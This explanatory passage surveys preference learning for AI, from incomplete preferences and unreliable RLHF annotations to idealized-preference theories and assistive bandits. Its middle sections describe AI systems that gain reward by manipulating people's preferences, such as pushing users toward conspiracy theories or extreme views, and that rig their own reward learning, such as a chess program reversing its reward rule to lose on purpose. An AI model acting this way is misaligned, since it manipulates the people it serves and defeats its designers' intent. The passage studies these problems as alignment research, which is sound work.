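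The keyboard experiment was small, with about 11 students in each fifth, but it suggests that both sides are partly right. Pricing a product also means ranking it against a sum of money. The students apparently had a ranking of keyboards and trackballs before anyone asked, but hadn't settled whether they would rather have a keyboard or $30.

### When there is no ranking to find

A person's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of outcomes, she neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good. This differs from uncertainty, where she has a ranking but doesn't know what it is. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem excludes incomplete preferences, because one of its axioms requires people to rank every pair of outcomes.

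Incompleteness is also different from indifference. If Alice were exactly indifferent between the library and the mine, an extra dollar a year at the library would make her prefer it. If her preferences were incomplete, she would probably still have no ranking. This test does not separate incompleteness from uncertainty, because someone who was unsure which career suited her would be just as unsure with the extra dollar.

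Experiential uncertainty and incomplete preferences differ in whether there is anything to learn. If a range of $5 to $30 for a wine reflects experiential uncertainty, tasting the wine should narrow it. If the range reflects incomplete preferences, tasting may leave it as wide as before. The people who had heard the scream still named arbitrary prices, which suggests incomplete preferences. But they may have found it hard to convert annoyance into cents, and so stayed close to the first number they saw, much as people stay close to their first reaction in Enke and Graeber's model. That would be computational uncertainty, which the experiment can't rule out.

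Another approach is to show people that their answers conflict. In emails that Sugden published, Daniel Kahneman described two cases he had observed informally. In one, people said whether they would pay for a theater ticket if they had lost the one they already had, and whether they would if they had lost the same amount in cash. People who considered the lost ticket first often said no, then changed that answer to yes after considering the lost cash. Those who considered the cash first said yes to both. On reflection, the people who changed their answer apparently found yes the better one.

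In Kahneman's other case, people chose between public health programs, and their choices depended on whether the researchers described the results as lives saved or lives lost. When people saw that their answers conflicted, they were "dumbfounded", and neither answer seemed to them the true one. Kahneman concluded that "completeness fails" here.

A system that mistakes incompleteness for uncertainty will keep questioning Alice, and her answers may depend only on how the questions are worded. But treating every trade she can't rank as acceptable is risky too. If she would buy or sell a bottle of wine at any price from $5 to $30, the system could sell hers for $10 and later buy it back for $25. She would not clearly object to either trade, but together they leave her with the same bottle and $15 less. The system can avoid this by making later trades consistent with earlier ones, as the students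 did with their prices.

### Which annotations express a preference

The Boltzmann formula cannot represent a missing preference. At most, it can give two options equal utility, which means indifference. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore allow that an annotator comparing two responses from an AI system may prefer the first, prefer the second, or have no preference and answer only because the task requires it.

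One answer from each annotator cannot show how strong that person's preference is, or whether they have one. Suppose 75 percent of the answers favor response A. Every annotator may lean towards A and pick it three times in four, or half of them may always pick A while the others have no preference and answer at random. Asking everyone a second time would help to distinguish these cases, because people would repeat their first answer 62.5 percent of the time in the first case and 75 percent in the second.

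Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotations into four kinds. Non-attitudes carry no information about what the annotator values, so developers should discard them or give them less weight. Constructed preferences carry some information, but they depend on wording and circumstances. Measurement artifacts come from faults in the task, such as confusing instructions. Genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and across wordings, and they help predict what the person does.

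They applied this scheme to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses. In 44 cases, an annotator had given exactly the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The researchers classed 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference that was still unsettled. One annotator gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could consider that answer balanced or evasive.

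The researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so these proportions do not describe annotations in general. In their wider comparison of 683 pairs of near-identical items, about 20 percent of the scores differed by 15 points or more. The classification also depends on judgment. A greeting offers no plausible basis for such different scores, but an annotator who clicked carelessly would leave the same record as one with no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies varied with wording and subject matter and persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, so carelessness cannot be the whole explanation.

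Discarding unstable answers can change the result. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better AI systems.

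### Choice blindness

People often fail to notice when someone secretly replaces their choice with the option they rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and detected only 13 percent of the swaps at the time.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online annotators each compare 20 pairs of AI responses. After each of four comparisons, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to explain their choice. The annotators missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91 percent).

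The annotators' written explanations suggest that some of them did have preferences. In 69 cases, the explanation fitted the response the annotator had originally chosen. These annotators had apparently read that response and remembered why they liked it, but hadn't looked closely at the new page.

In another 42 cases, the explanation fitted the swapped response. One annotator had chosen an account of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised a detail that appeared only in the other response. These annotators may have had a weak preference or none, or they may have justified whichever response they were shown. In the remaining 71 cases, the explanations were too vague to show anything.

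Wu did not ask people to compare the same pairs again, so the study cannot show whether their first choices were stable. The 91 percent also doesn't measure how many labels in RLHF data are wrong, since ordinary annotation software doesn't swap people's choices. The swap may itself change what people want. Wu cites earlier work in which people chose between faces, and secretly swapping their choices affected what they chose later.

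In a separate experiment, Wu tested how unreliable labels affect reward models, which learn from annotators' comparisons how to score responses. Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in about 160,000 existing comparisons and trained two kinds of model on the result. For the smaller model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16 percent of the labels were wrong. For the larger one, it halved at about 33 percent. Yet reversing 10 percent of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred response by only 0.9 percentage points.

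If 80 percent of annotators prefer response A to response B, reversing 20 percent of the labels at random leaves 68 percent in favor of A. Under the Boltzmann formula with β at 1, the inferred difference in utility falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher. A developer who checks only which response scores higher will therefore see little wrong.

Reversed labels did much more damage in close comparisons. When Wu reversed the 30 percent of labels where the two responses' scores were closest, the reward models learned almost nothing useful. Reversing the 30 percent with the widest gaps left most of the signal intact. If missing and constructed preferences are most common in close comparisons, as seems likely, experiments with random errors will understate the harm those preferences do.

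### Why a system may gain by changing preferences

A system that learns from people's answers can also influence those answers. Russell gives the example of algorithms that select what people see on social media. An algorithm rewarded for clicks can get more of them by showing people things they already like, or by making their tastes more predictable. Russell argues that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so an algorithm may get more clicks by making people's views more extreme. A household robot could likewise score better by getting its owner to want things that are easy to provide.

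Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a man named Bob. At each step, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first values being shown them at −100, but the first showing turns him into a believer, and he values each later one at +100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at every step and is rewarded according to his current preferences, it loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, so it breaks even after two steps and is 800 ahead after ten. By Bob's original preferences, the same ten steps are worth −1,000.

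Designers can't solve this problem by forbidding all influence on people's preferences. As Russell points out, a useful robot changes its owner's life, and that is likely to affect what the owner wants.

### Learning processes that a system can rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two conditions meant to stop a system from steering what it learns. A learning process is unriggable if, at every stage, the system's behavior makes no difference to the reward function it will learn on average:

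sum over every history h of P(h | π) × R(h) is the same for every policy π

Here a policy π is a rule for choosing actions, a history h is a complete record of what the system does and observes, and R(h) is the average reward function that the process infers from that record. Under the stricter condition, the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the system cannot alter. Learning then means finding out those facts.

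Their example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success is easier for a banker, so the banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child asks the mother. Suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever career the child adopts. The child still gets 9 by asking her and only 1 by asking the father, so the child accepts a pointless loss to get the answer that brings more reward.

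If the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know what they will say, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but can still be influenced. The child has even odds of each career whichever parent it asks, but when the parents disagree, its career depends on which one it asks.

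An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which color a chess program will play, and the program earns a reward if it wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward if it loses. White and Black are still equally likely to be the color whose win earns the reward, so the process is unriggable. But the program will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

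Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, by having the system aim at what people would have said if nobody had switched it on. Such a system gains nothing by manipulating what they actually say. However, designers have to settle a great deal in advance, even what counts as "asking" and "a parent". A process that people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable.

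The method is also less helpful when people construct their preferences. The keyboard experiment suggests that a sales assistant could raise the value customers put on a product by first mentioning a high number, without lying or overturning any preference they already had. Under Armstrong and colleagues' method, the assistant would aim at the price a customer would have named without the assistant there. The assistant could not manipulate that price, but the price might depend just as much on another number she had happened to see.

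### Which preferences should count

Even a system that never tried to steer anyone would need to know whose preferences to serve when a person's earlier and later selves disagree. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a weakness in each:

| Preferences that the system serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards the system for turning Bob into a believer |
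| Their preferences at the end | Does the same, even over a single step |
| Their preferences at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Those they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them improve their preferences |
| Those at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves the system with nothing to do |
| Those at the present moment, ignoring the future | Makes the system less capable and still allows clickbait |
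| One set that the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to decide which set that is |
| Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Ulysses wanted his sailors to serve his initial preferences when he told them to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. A system that does this protects Bob if it starts serving him before he becomes a believer, but keeps him a believer if it starts afterwards. Serving initial preferences can also make people unhappy. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. The system would push him into poetry and keep him there.

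The last answer in the table, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, permits a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case only doing nothing qualifies, because every showing is worse than that by his original preferences.

This rule doesn't separate preference update from preference change, because Carroll and colleagues model changes in a person's whole state of mind, including her beliefs. If Harriet is convinced that she would hate durian, she values a durian salad below no salad. The rule would therefore forbid the system from serving her one, even if a single bite would show her that she had liked durian all along.

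The mathematics also can't determine which influences are welcome. Bob's numbers would equally fit a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting the same numbers differently can make the influence seem desirable. They also assume that the system already knows how a person's preferences would develop, and that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, though it can be hard to define in practice.

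Russell suggests that machines could learn which processes of preference change people find acceptable. He asks about processes instead of particular changes because someone who says she wants to want less cake already prefers a future with less cake in it. People might accept changes that came from traveling the world or thinking alone for a while, and reject those that came from a blow to the head. Carroll and colleagues' model can't directly express such preferences, though they think adding a way to do so could help. It would protect Bob if he had objected in advance to the way conspiracy theories win people over. But his views about acceptable influence can change along with his other preferences, and once he believes the theories, he may approve of how he came to believe them.

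## By what standard a preference can be mistaken

If Bob approves of his own conversion, asking him will not show that he wants the wrong things. Anyone who thinks he wants the wrong things must be judging his preferences by some standard other than his present opinion. Philosophers and economists have proposed several standards, and we can test them on Harriet, who refuses durian without having tasted it but would love it if she tried it. Most people would call her refusal a mistake, so a good standard should explain why it is one.

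Consistency is the least demanding standard. It rules out circular preferences like the pizza eater's. But Harriet turns down durian every time, so her preferences are consistent and, by this standard, not mistaken.

Harriet's preference against durian is mistaken by a standard based on happiness, because eating it would give her pleasure. But Harsanyi argues in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that people want more than pleasant states of mind. They want real success and real affection, and would not settle for an illusion of them even if they could never tell the difference. Parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want their children's happiness, not their own. A happiness standard therefore gives the right result for durian but would give the wrong one for many of Harriet's other preferences.

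### Manifest and true preferences

In 1977, Harsanyi proposed a standard that starts from a person's own wants. Her manifest preferences are the ones her behavior shows, including any that come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew every relevant fact, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a fit state to choose. In a later paper, he calls these informed preferences and calls an actual preference mistaken if it conflicts with them.

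Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, although medicine A is the best treatment and B would do little for him. In the sense that matters to Harsanyi, Ron prefers A, because he would ask for it if he knew the medical facts.

Harsanyi wanted to say that people sometimes want what is bad for them, without letting anyone else decide what is good for them. He therefore leaves hard cases to the person's own careful judgment. If a drug addict has thought it through and seriously wants to quit, that is his informed preference, even if he gives in to the next craving. If he has thought it through and decided he is better off continuing, Harsanyi accepts that too. But Harsanyi doesn't count what he calls spurious preferences, such as a neurotic compulsion to wash one's hands all day, or a taste someone has talked himself into because it seems sophisticated.

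Whether Harriet's refusal is mistaken by this standard depends on what counts as a fact. She could learn everything a botanist knows about durian and still refuse it. But it is also a fact that she would love it, and if she knew that, she would ask for some. Harsanyi's definition correctly classifies her refusal as mistaken only if the relevant facts include her own reactions, which she usually cannot learn by reading.

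### The full-information argument

Later versions of this standard, called full-information accounts, describe in more detail how the person would take in the facts. In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his name for confronting it repeatedly and vividly with the relevant information. In 1986, Peter Railton asked what a person would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning.

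The last part of Railton's version matters because an informed self has different needs. A LessWrong forum post by crazy88 and a co-author gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and has to look up when it starts. His fully informed self already knows and doesn't want to look it up, but would advise him to do so. Similarly, a Harriet who knew exactly how durian tastes might no longer be curious about it, but she would still tell the actual Harriet to try some.

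The argument for this kind of account runs roughly as follows:

1. What is good for a person depends on what she herself wants.
2. Some of her present wants rest on ignorance or bad reasoning, and satisfying them may do her no good.
3. If she were fully informed and thinking clearly, her wants would not have these faults.
4. Her informed self may need different things, so what counts is what that self would want for her as she actually is.
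5. So what is good for her is what she would want for her actual self if she were fully informed and thinking clearly.

*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces the first premise to the intuition that we should not judge a person's life by aims completely alien to her own. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, supports the second premise with two examples. In one, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. In the other, which is similar to Harriet's case, Sobel imagines that he has no desire to eat pineapple but would love it if he tasted it.

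The philosopher David Enoch objects that the first two premises are in tension. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because there is a correct time, which a faulty watch may not show. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to check. Enoch argues that if Harriet's desires determine what is good for her, there is likewise no reason to correct them first. Anyone who corrects them seems to think that something was already good for her, whatever she wanted.

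Sobel replies that the information is meant to ensure that Harriet's desire is about the real option. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream people like best, in which tasters clear their palates so that toothpaste does not spoil the first flavor. The test gives them a better idea of what each flavor is like, but their own liking decides which is best. Harriet has turned down durian as she imagines it. Her opinion of the real fruit is what counts, and she has yet to form one. This answers Enoch in the case of durian, because she would be discovering a taste she already has.

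### Judging lives instead of fruit

Sobel criticized full-information accounts before he wrote this defense of informed desires. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he argued that nobody could do the job these accounts give to the informed self. He started from the claims that a person can judge some lives only by living them and that living one life can make her unable to experience another without bias.

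Suppose the informed Alice lives her possible lives one after another and remembers them all. If she arrives at the library after forty years of mining, she won't experience it as the actual Alice would. The order may also affect her verdict. If she always rates the first life 6 and the second 5, because the second seems a little stale, she will recommend whichever life she tried first.

The alternative is to wipe her memory after each life and restore all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it, and Sobel suggests that regaining so many memories at once might drive her insane. Even if it didn't, she might see the actual Alice's limited life as we would see our own life after severe brain damage, and conclude that Alice would be better off dead. Alice's outlook also changes with age, so there is an informed Alice for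 each stage of her life, and these may disagree.

Connie Rosati raised two more objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. One is that the informed self may care about things the actual person doesn't care about. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to. The other is that the informed self may be impossible. To appreciate both a life attentive to other people's feelings and a cheerfully insensitive one, she would have to be able to become either kind of person completely. Rosati doubts that anyone so changeable would have enough character left to prefer one life to the other.

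These objections have little force in the case of Harriet and the durian. She can taste two fruits on the same afternoon, rinsing her mouth in between, and eating them doesn't make her a different person. She only learns about a taste she already has, whereas the informed self in the chocolate example has a taste that the actual person lacks. The objections apply when learning what a life is like would also change the person's preferences.

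Some philosophers also defend the accounts for whole lives. Norlin suggests counting only what the person is capable of knowing, not everything there is to know, which Rosati might accept. Sarch (2010) rejects the chocolate objection's premise that something can be good for you only if you are capable of caring about it. Rosati also argues that these accounts tie people to their present motives and so cannot help them decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals for herself are among her motives.

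*Against utilitarianism*, by the writer Gwern, points out that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never errs, which no theory about finite minds can supply. It also describes Stephen Campbell's proposal to compare lives two at a time and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as people do with ice cream. Someone who needs only good advice can accept such a ranking. But if "good for Alice" means whatever the informed Alice would choose, her choice can't be approximately right, because there is no separate fact for it to approximate.

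### Russell's two films

Russell's own test, on pages 236 and 237 of *Human Compatible*, also compares two lives. He imagines that a person could experience two films, each a compressed version of a future life she might have, and then say which life she would rather lead. Harriet would eat durian in one film and not in the other. Having tasted it, she would choose the life with durian, so by this test her refusal to eat it is a mistake.

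The test avoids some of Sobel's difficulties, because nobody has to hold every possible life in mind at once. If Alice's answers are transitive, she can find the best of 100 lives with 99 comparisons by always keeping the winner. Checking that her answers are transitive would take 4,950 comparisons, one for every pair. The test doesn't guarantee that they would be, and she still has to watch one film before the other, so the order may sway her.

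A year of night shifts is hard largely because it is long, so a film that compresses the year into a minute may make it look easy. To convey the full weariness of the year, the film would have to produce that feeling by some means other than showing her what happens, and whoever made it would have to decide how strong the feeling should be.

A film that shows a life from the inside also leaves out whatever the person never notices. Suppose Alice's friends are fond of her in one possible life, and in another they despise her but hide it perfectly. The two films would be identical, though she would surely prefer the first life if she knew the difference. Harsanyi makes this point about illusions, and it means the films need a narrator to supply the missing facts.

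The hardest question is how much of the future person's mind the viewer should share. If a film of heroin addiction gave Alice the addict's craving and the satisfaction of relieving it, she might choose that life. If it let her watch without feeling the craving, she would judge by her present values but would not fully know what the life was like. Harriet's case doesn't raise this question, because the woman eating durian in the film wants the same things as the woman watching it.

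### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky faced the same question in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes a goal for an extremely capable machine. The machine should follow "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we would like to be. It should act where different people's wishes, extrapolated in this way, agree.

In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, which crazy88 co-wrote, Yudkowsky explains the basic method using the example of a man who is about to drink bleach, thinking it is water. An accurate model of the man predicts that he will drink it. The machine should separate the man's values from his beliefs in that model, replace his beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. The second run shows that he wants water.

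We can do the same for Harriet with the earlier fruit values (10 if she likes it, −4 if she doesn't, 0 for her usual fruit). If she gives herself a 5 percent chance of liking durian, its expected value is −3.3, and she refuses. If the machine has good evidence that the chance is 90 percent, the same values give 8.6, and the extrapolated Harriet asks for durian. The method works only if we can separate her values from her beliefs. If she objects to eating anything that smells of sewage, however good it tastes, that is a value, and she may still refuse durian even with better information about its taste.

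Yudkowsky would judge an addict's desires by the values the person held before the addiction. He expects that if he became addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea, and he doesn't want a machine to give him heroin for that reason. His present values would include wanting some of his future desires fulfilled, but a future desire would not count just because it was strong. This standard handles heroin better than showing the person a film that transmits the craving. It works less well for parenthood, where many people would want their later values to count for something.

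The LessWrong post points out that the proposal avoids some of the philosophers' objections because it is a way to find out what people value, not a definition of value. The post suggests handling disagreement among a person's informed selves with a parliament, an idea inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine would simulate versions of the person that had developed from different starting times and along different paths, and these versions would vote and trade with one another. No member would need to live several lives and forget them, but none would have lived every life, and the outcome would depend on which versions got a seat. If most of a person's possible lives would drive her mad, picking members at random could produce what the post calls "a vote by the mad".

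Yudkowsky calls the gaps and inconsistencies in what a person wants "muddle". Some of it would disappear as the person learned more, but some might remain, as it might for the people whom Kahneman's public health programs left dumbfounded. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his comment that turning a messy model of a person into a coherent set of wishes takes more than adding knowledge and running the model forward.

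### Whether anyone is there to consult

All these standards assume that a definite preference remains once a person's errors are removed, and many behavioral economists assume the same. When someone's choices are inconsistent, these economists treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to work out what she would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to reason and perfect self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification.

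Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that preference purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They describe an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. In another, workers choosing a free snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungrier, whatever time the snack would arrive. Both inconsistencies look irrational, but they don't show which price or which snack was the mistake.

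Infante and colleagues' main example is Joe, who chooses between a cream cake and a piece of fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. They imagine a "SuperReasoner" who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to decide how much each of these matters, and Infante and colleagues know of no procedure that would settle it. He might reason perfectly and still feel drawn to whichever was displayed more prominently.

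Hausman replied that we can often tell what matters most to a real person without imagining another person inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he would be better off with the fruit. Hausman also suggested finding out what people prefer by running experiments that present the options without bias.

*'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) replies by distinguishing Joe in the cafeteria from Joe in front of the mirror. At the mirror he attends to his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria he thinks that small pleasures and a little spontaneity matter too, and he might have regretted being unable to afford the cake. Asking Joe which is the real one doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is. Infante and colleagues argue against the idea of unbiased experiments by citing the conflict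 between choices and prices that Slovic and Lichtenstein reported, where neither way of asking is obviously biased.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to save purification by replacing the flawless reasoner with structural rationality, which requires only that a person's attitudes fit together. This removes the need for an inner agent, but it doesn't settle how much students value a mug, because their attitudes could fit together at $3.12, $7.12 or any price in between.

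Hausman's evidence can still settle some cases. If Joe regrets the cake at the mirror, at the office and in the cafeteria queue, we have good reason to think he prefers the fruit. His regrets are much weaker evidence if they disappear whenever he is hungry. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that people make real mistakes when they overpay for energy that a rival company sells for less, since everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Harriet's refusal resembles this mistake more than it resembles Joe's choice of cake. She has a false belief about how she would react to durian, and her reaction would be the same wherever the waiter put it.

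### Judging the assistant instead

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), propose that developers stop treating preferences as the target. They argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values, that people may have no common scale for the things they value, and that expected utility theory doesn't say which preferences are acceptable. They want AI systems to follow norms suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and want the people affected to negotiate and agree on those norms.

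Under such norms, a good waiter might tell Harriet that many people who expect to hate durian end up loving it, offer her a small piece and accept her answer. Nobody would need a theory of her true preferences to see that the waiter had behaved well. But the norms cover only the waiter's conduct, not what Harriet loses by refusing, and the waiter needs some idea of that loss to know whether the offer is worth making. The people negotiating the norms may also be mistaken about what they want from an assistant.

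### How the standards treat each kind of uncertainty

| Standard | Experiential | Computational | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Badly: an untested guess can be consistent | Partly: detects conflicting answers but not which is wrong | Badly: false beliefs can be consistent |
| True preferences | Well, if the facts include the person's own reactions | Well, if careful thought leads to one answer | Well |
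| Full information | Well for a fruit, badly for a life that changes the judge | Well, under the same condition | Well |
| Two films | Well for a fruit, less well for feelings that build up over years | Partly: shows where options lead but leaves the weighing to her | Badly for facts she would never notice |
| Extrapolated volition | Well, if her values and beliefs can be separated | Well, unless muddle remains | Well |
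| Role norms | Leaves the question open | Leaves the question open | Partly: can require an assistant to be truthful |

The idealizing standards are easiest to apply to informational uncertainty. Ron can learn which medicine works without becoming a different person, and he can check the answer afterwards by seeing whether he gets better.

These standards can handle computational uncertainty in Go, where unlimited time to think would settle which move is best. But if Alice's judgment would still depend on which career she considered first, even with unlimited time, the standards can show that some of her choices rest on errors without identifying a single career as the one she truly prefers.

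## Learning what someone wants while they are still learning it

Harriet doesn't know whether she would like durian. She finds out by trying things, so a system that helps her has to learn from choices she makes before she knows what she likes.

The standard model of this kind of learning is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A person chooses repeatedly among several options. Each option gives a random reward with a fixed average that she doesn't know at the start, so with every choice she gets a reward and learns about the option she chose. The fruit calculation was a small problem of this kind. Regret is the reward she loses by not always choosing the best option. If the best option gives 0.8 on average and another gives 0.5, choosing the second ten times adds 3 to her regret.

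Even the best strategy involves some regret, because someone still learning what she wants has to keep checking options that look worse in case her early results misled her. In general, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The logarithm grows slowly, only doubling between a thousand rounds and a million.

### A bandit with an assistant

Chan and colleagues added a helper to this model and called the result the assistive multi-armed bandit. Each round has three steps:

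1. The person suggests an option, based on her experience so far.
2. The system sees her suggestion and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person receives the reward from the option the system picked. The system never sees the reward.

Suppose Harriet suggests a dish for lunch each day, a system places the order, and only she tastes the food. The system has to work out how good the lunch was from what she suggests on later days.

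This is easy if Harriet already knows which lunch is best and suggests it more often than any other. The system can count her suggestions and order whichever dish she has suggested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the total regret then stays finite, however many lunches she orders. For two options, the limit is

total expected regret ≤ gap / (√f − √g)²

where gap is the difference between the options' average rewards, and f and g are the proportions of the time that she suggests the better and the worse one. If the gap is 1 and she is Boltzmann-rational with β at 1, she suggests the better lunch 73 percent of the time, and the limit is about 8.8. Ordering for herself, she would lose about 269 over a thousand lunches. The system does better because it follows the majority of her suggestions and so ignores her slips.

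No system can offer the same guarantee to someone who is still learning what they want. The system has no information that Harriet lacks, so the two together can't do better than the best strategy for someone who faces the bandit alone, and that strategy's regret keeps growing.

### How a person and a system get stuck together

Counting a person's suggestions can fail badly when they are still learning what they want. Chan and colleagues prove this for a problem with one known option and one unknown one, where a greedy learner always suggests the option with the best average result so far.

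Suppose Harriet's usual soup is worth 0.5 to her every day. Lunch from a new noodle shop is worth 1 to her on 80 percent of days and 0 on the rest, so it averages 0.8, but she doesn't know that. She suggests the noodles once to see what they are like, and after that she always suggests the lunch with the higher average so far. The system orders whichever lunch she has suggested most often, or her latest suggestion if there is a tie.

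1. On the first day, Harriet suggests noodles and the system orders them. There is a 20 percent chance that they are bad, in which case her average for noodles is 0.
2. On the second day, she suggests soup, because 0.5 is more than 0. She has now suggested each dish once, so the system follows her latest suggestion. She eats the soup and learns nothing new about noodles.
3. On the third day, she suggests soup again, for the same reason. Soup now leads by two suggestions to one.
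4. Every later day goes the same way. After a hundred days, soup leads by 99 to 1.

If her first lunch is bad, Harriet loses 0.3 a day on average and never finds out. The chance of a bad first lunch is 20 percent, so her expected loss is at least 0.06 a day, and it never shrinks. The system grows more confident that she prefers soup, as it did when she kept refusing durian.

A greedy Harriet would have got stuck even without the system. The system could have helped her get unstuck by ordering noodles a few more times, but it assumed she already knew her own tastes, so it had no reason to.

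### Making sure that everything gets tried

Chan and colleagues also show how to avoid the trap. On a few days fixed in advance, the system ignores Harriet's suggestion and orders each option in turn. On other days, it orders whatever she has suggested most often. These forced trials have to continue forever while becoming rarer. If they fall on days whose number is a perfect square, they take up 100 of the first 10,000 days and 1,000 of the first million.

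With enough forced trials, Harriet's average for each option approaches its true average. Two good noodle lunches after the bad one would raise her average for noodles to two thirds, and she would start suggesting them. The best option eventually becomes her most frequent suggestion, and the average regret per round falls to zero. This may take a long time, since her suggestions of noodles would first have to outnumber all her old suggestions of soup.

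The proof holds even if Harriet doesn't explore and makes random slips, as long as she suggests the option with the best results so far more often than any other. She would fail this condition if she kept suggesting soup out of loyalty after the noodles had given better results.

### A poor learner who is easy to help

Some people who learn badly on their own are very easy to help. Suppose every lunch is either good or bad, and Harriet has two places to choose from, one that is good 80 percent of the time and one that is good 40 percent of the time. She follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, which means she suggests the same place again after a good lunch and the other place after a bad one. She leaves the better place after one visit in five and the worse place after three in five, so she eats at the worse place a quarter of the time. Her average reward is 0.7, compared with 0.8 if she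 always ate at the better place. She never improves, because her rule uses only the most recent lunch.

A system that understands her rule can work out the result of every lunch from what she suggests next. After the system orders noodles, it knows they were good if she suggests noodles again the next day and bad if she suggests anything else. It can therefore apply the best possible bandit strategy on her behalf. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair's regret then matches the lowest that any learner could achieve alone.

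After one bad lunch at the best restaurant in town, Harriet suggests going elsewhere, but the system should often send her back. To do this, it must treat her suggestions as reports on the previous lunch instead of requests for the next one.

There is also a limit on how well a system can do if the person reveals too little. To pick the wrong option among N with a probability of at most f, it needs suggestions that carry at least

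(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which option is best, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. For a 10 percent error rate, that is 0.8 bits with four options and 2.6 bits with sixteen. A skilled learner whose suggestions are partly random may therefore be harder to help than a crude one whose suggestions are easy to decode. In the simulations that Chan and colleagues ran, strategies that revealed more about the best option in the first five rounds led to lower regret with assistance (correlation −0.82).

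### The price of the wrong human model

The simulations used four options over 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of either 1 or 0, and its chance of giving 1 was drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 percent. Always choosing the best option would give an average total of 40, and choosing at random would give 25.

Chan and colleagues wrote programs to play the part of the person. One was an expert who knew the best option and occasionally chose at random. The other five were learners. The ε-greedy learner took the option with the best results so far 90 percent of the time and chose at random otherwise. The Thompson-sampling learner chose each option with the probability that it was the best, given the results so far. Another followed win-stay-lose-shift. The upper-credible-limit learner favored options that might still prove good, a strategy that psychologists have used to model people, and the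 Gittins-index learner followed a nearly optimal strategy. The researchers trained a neural network to assist each program, then tested every assistant with every program. The table shows how much assistance changed the total reward:

| Simulated person | Assistant with the right model | Assistant that assumed an expert |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy learner | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
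| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
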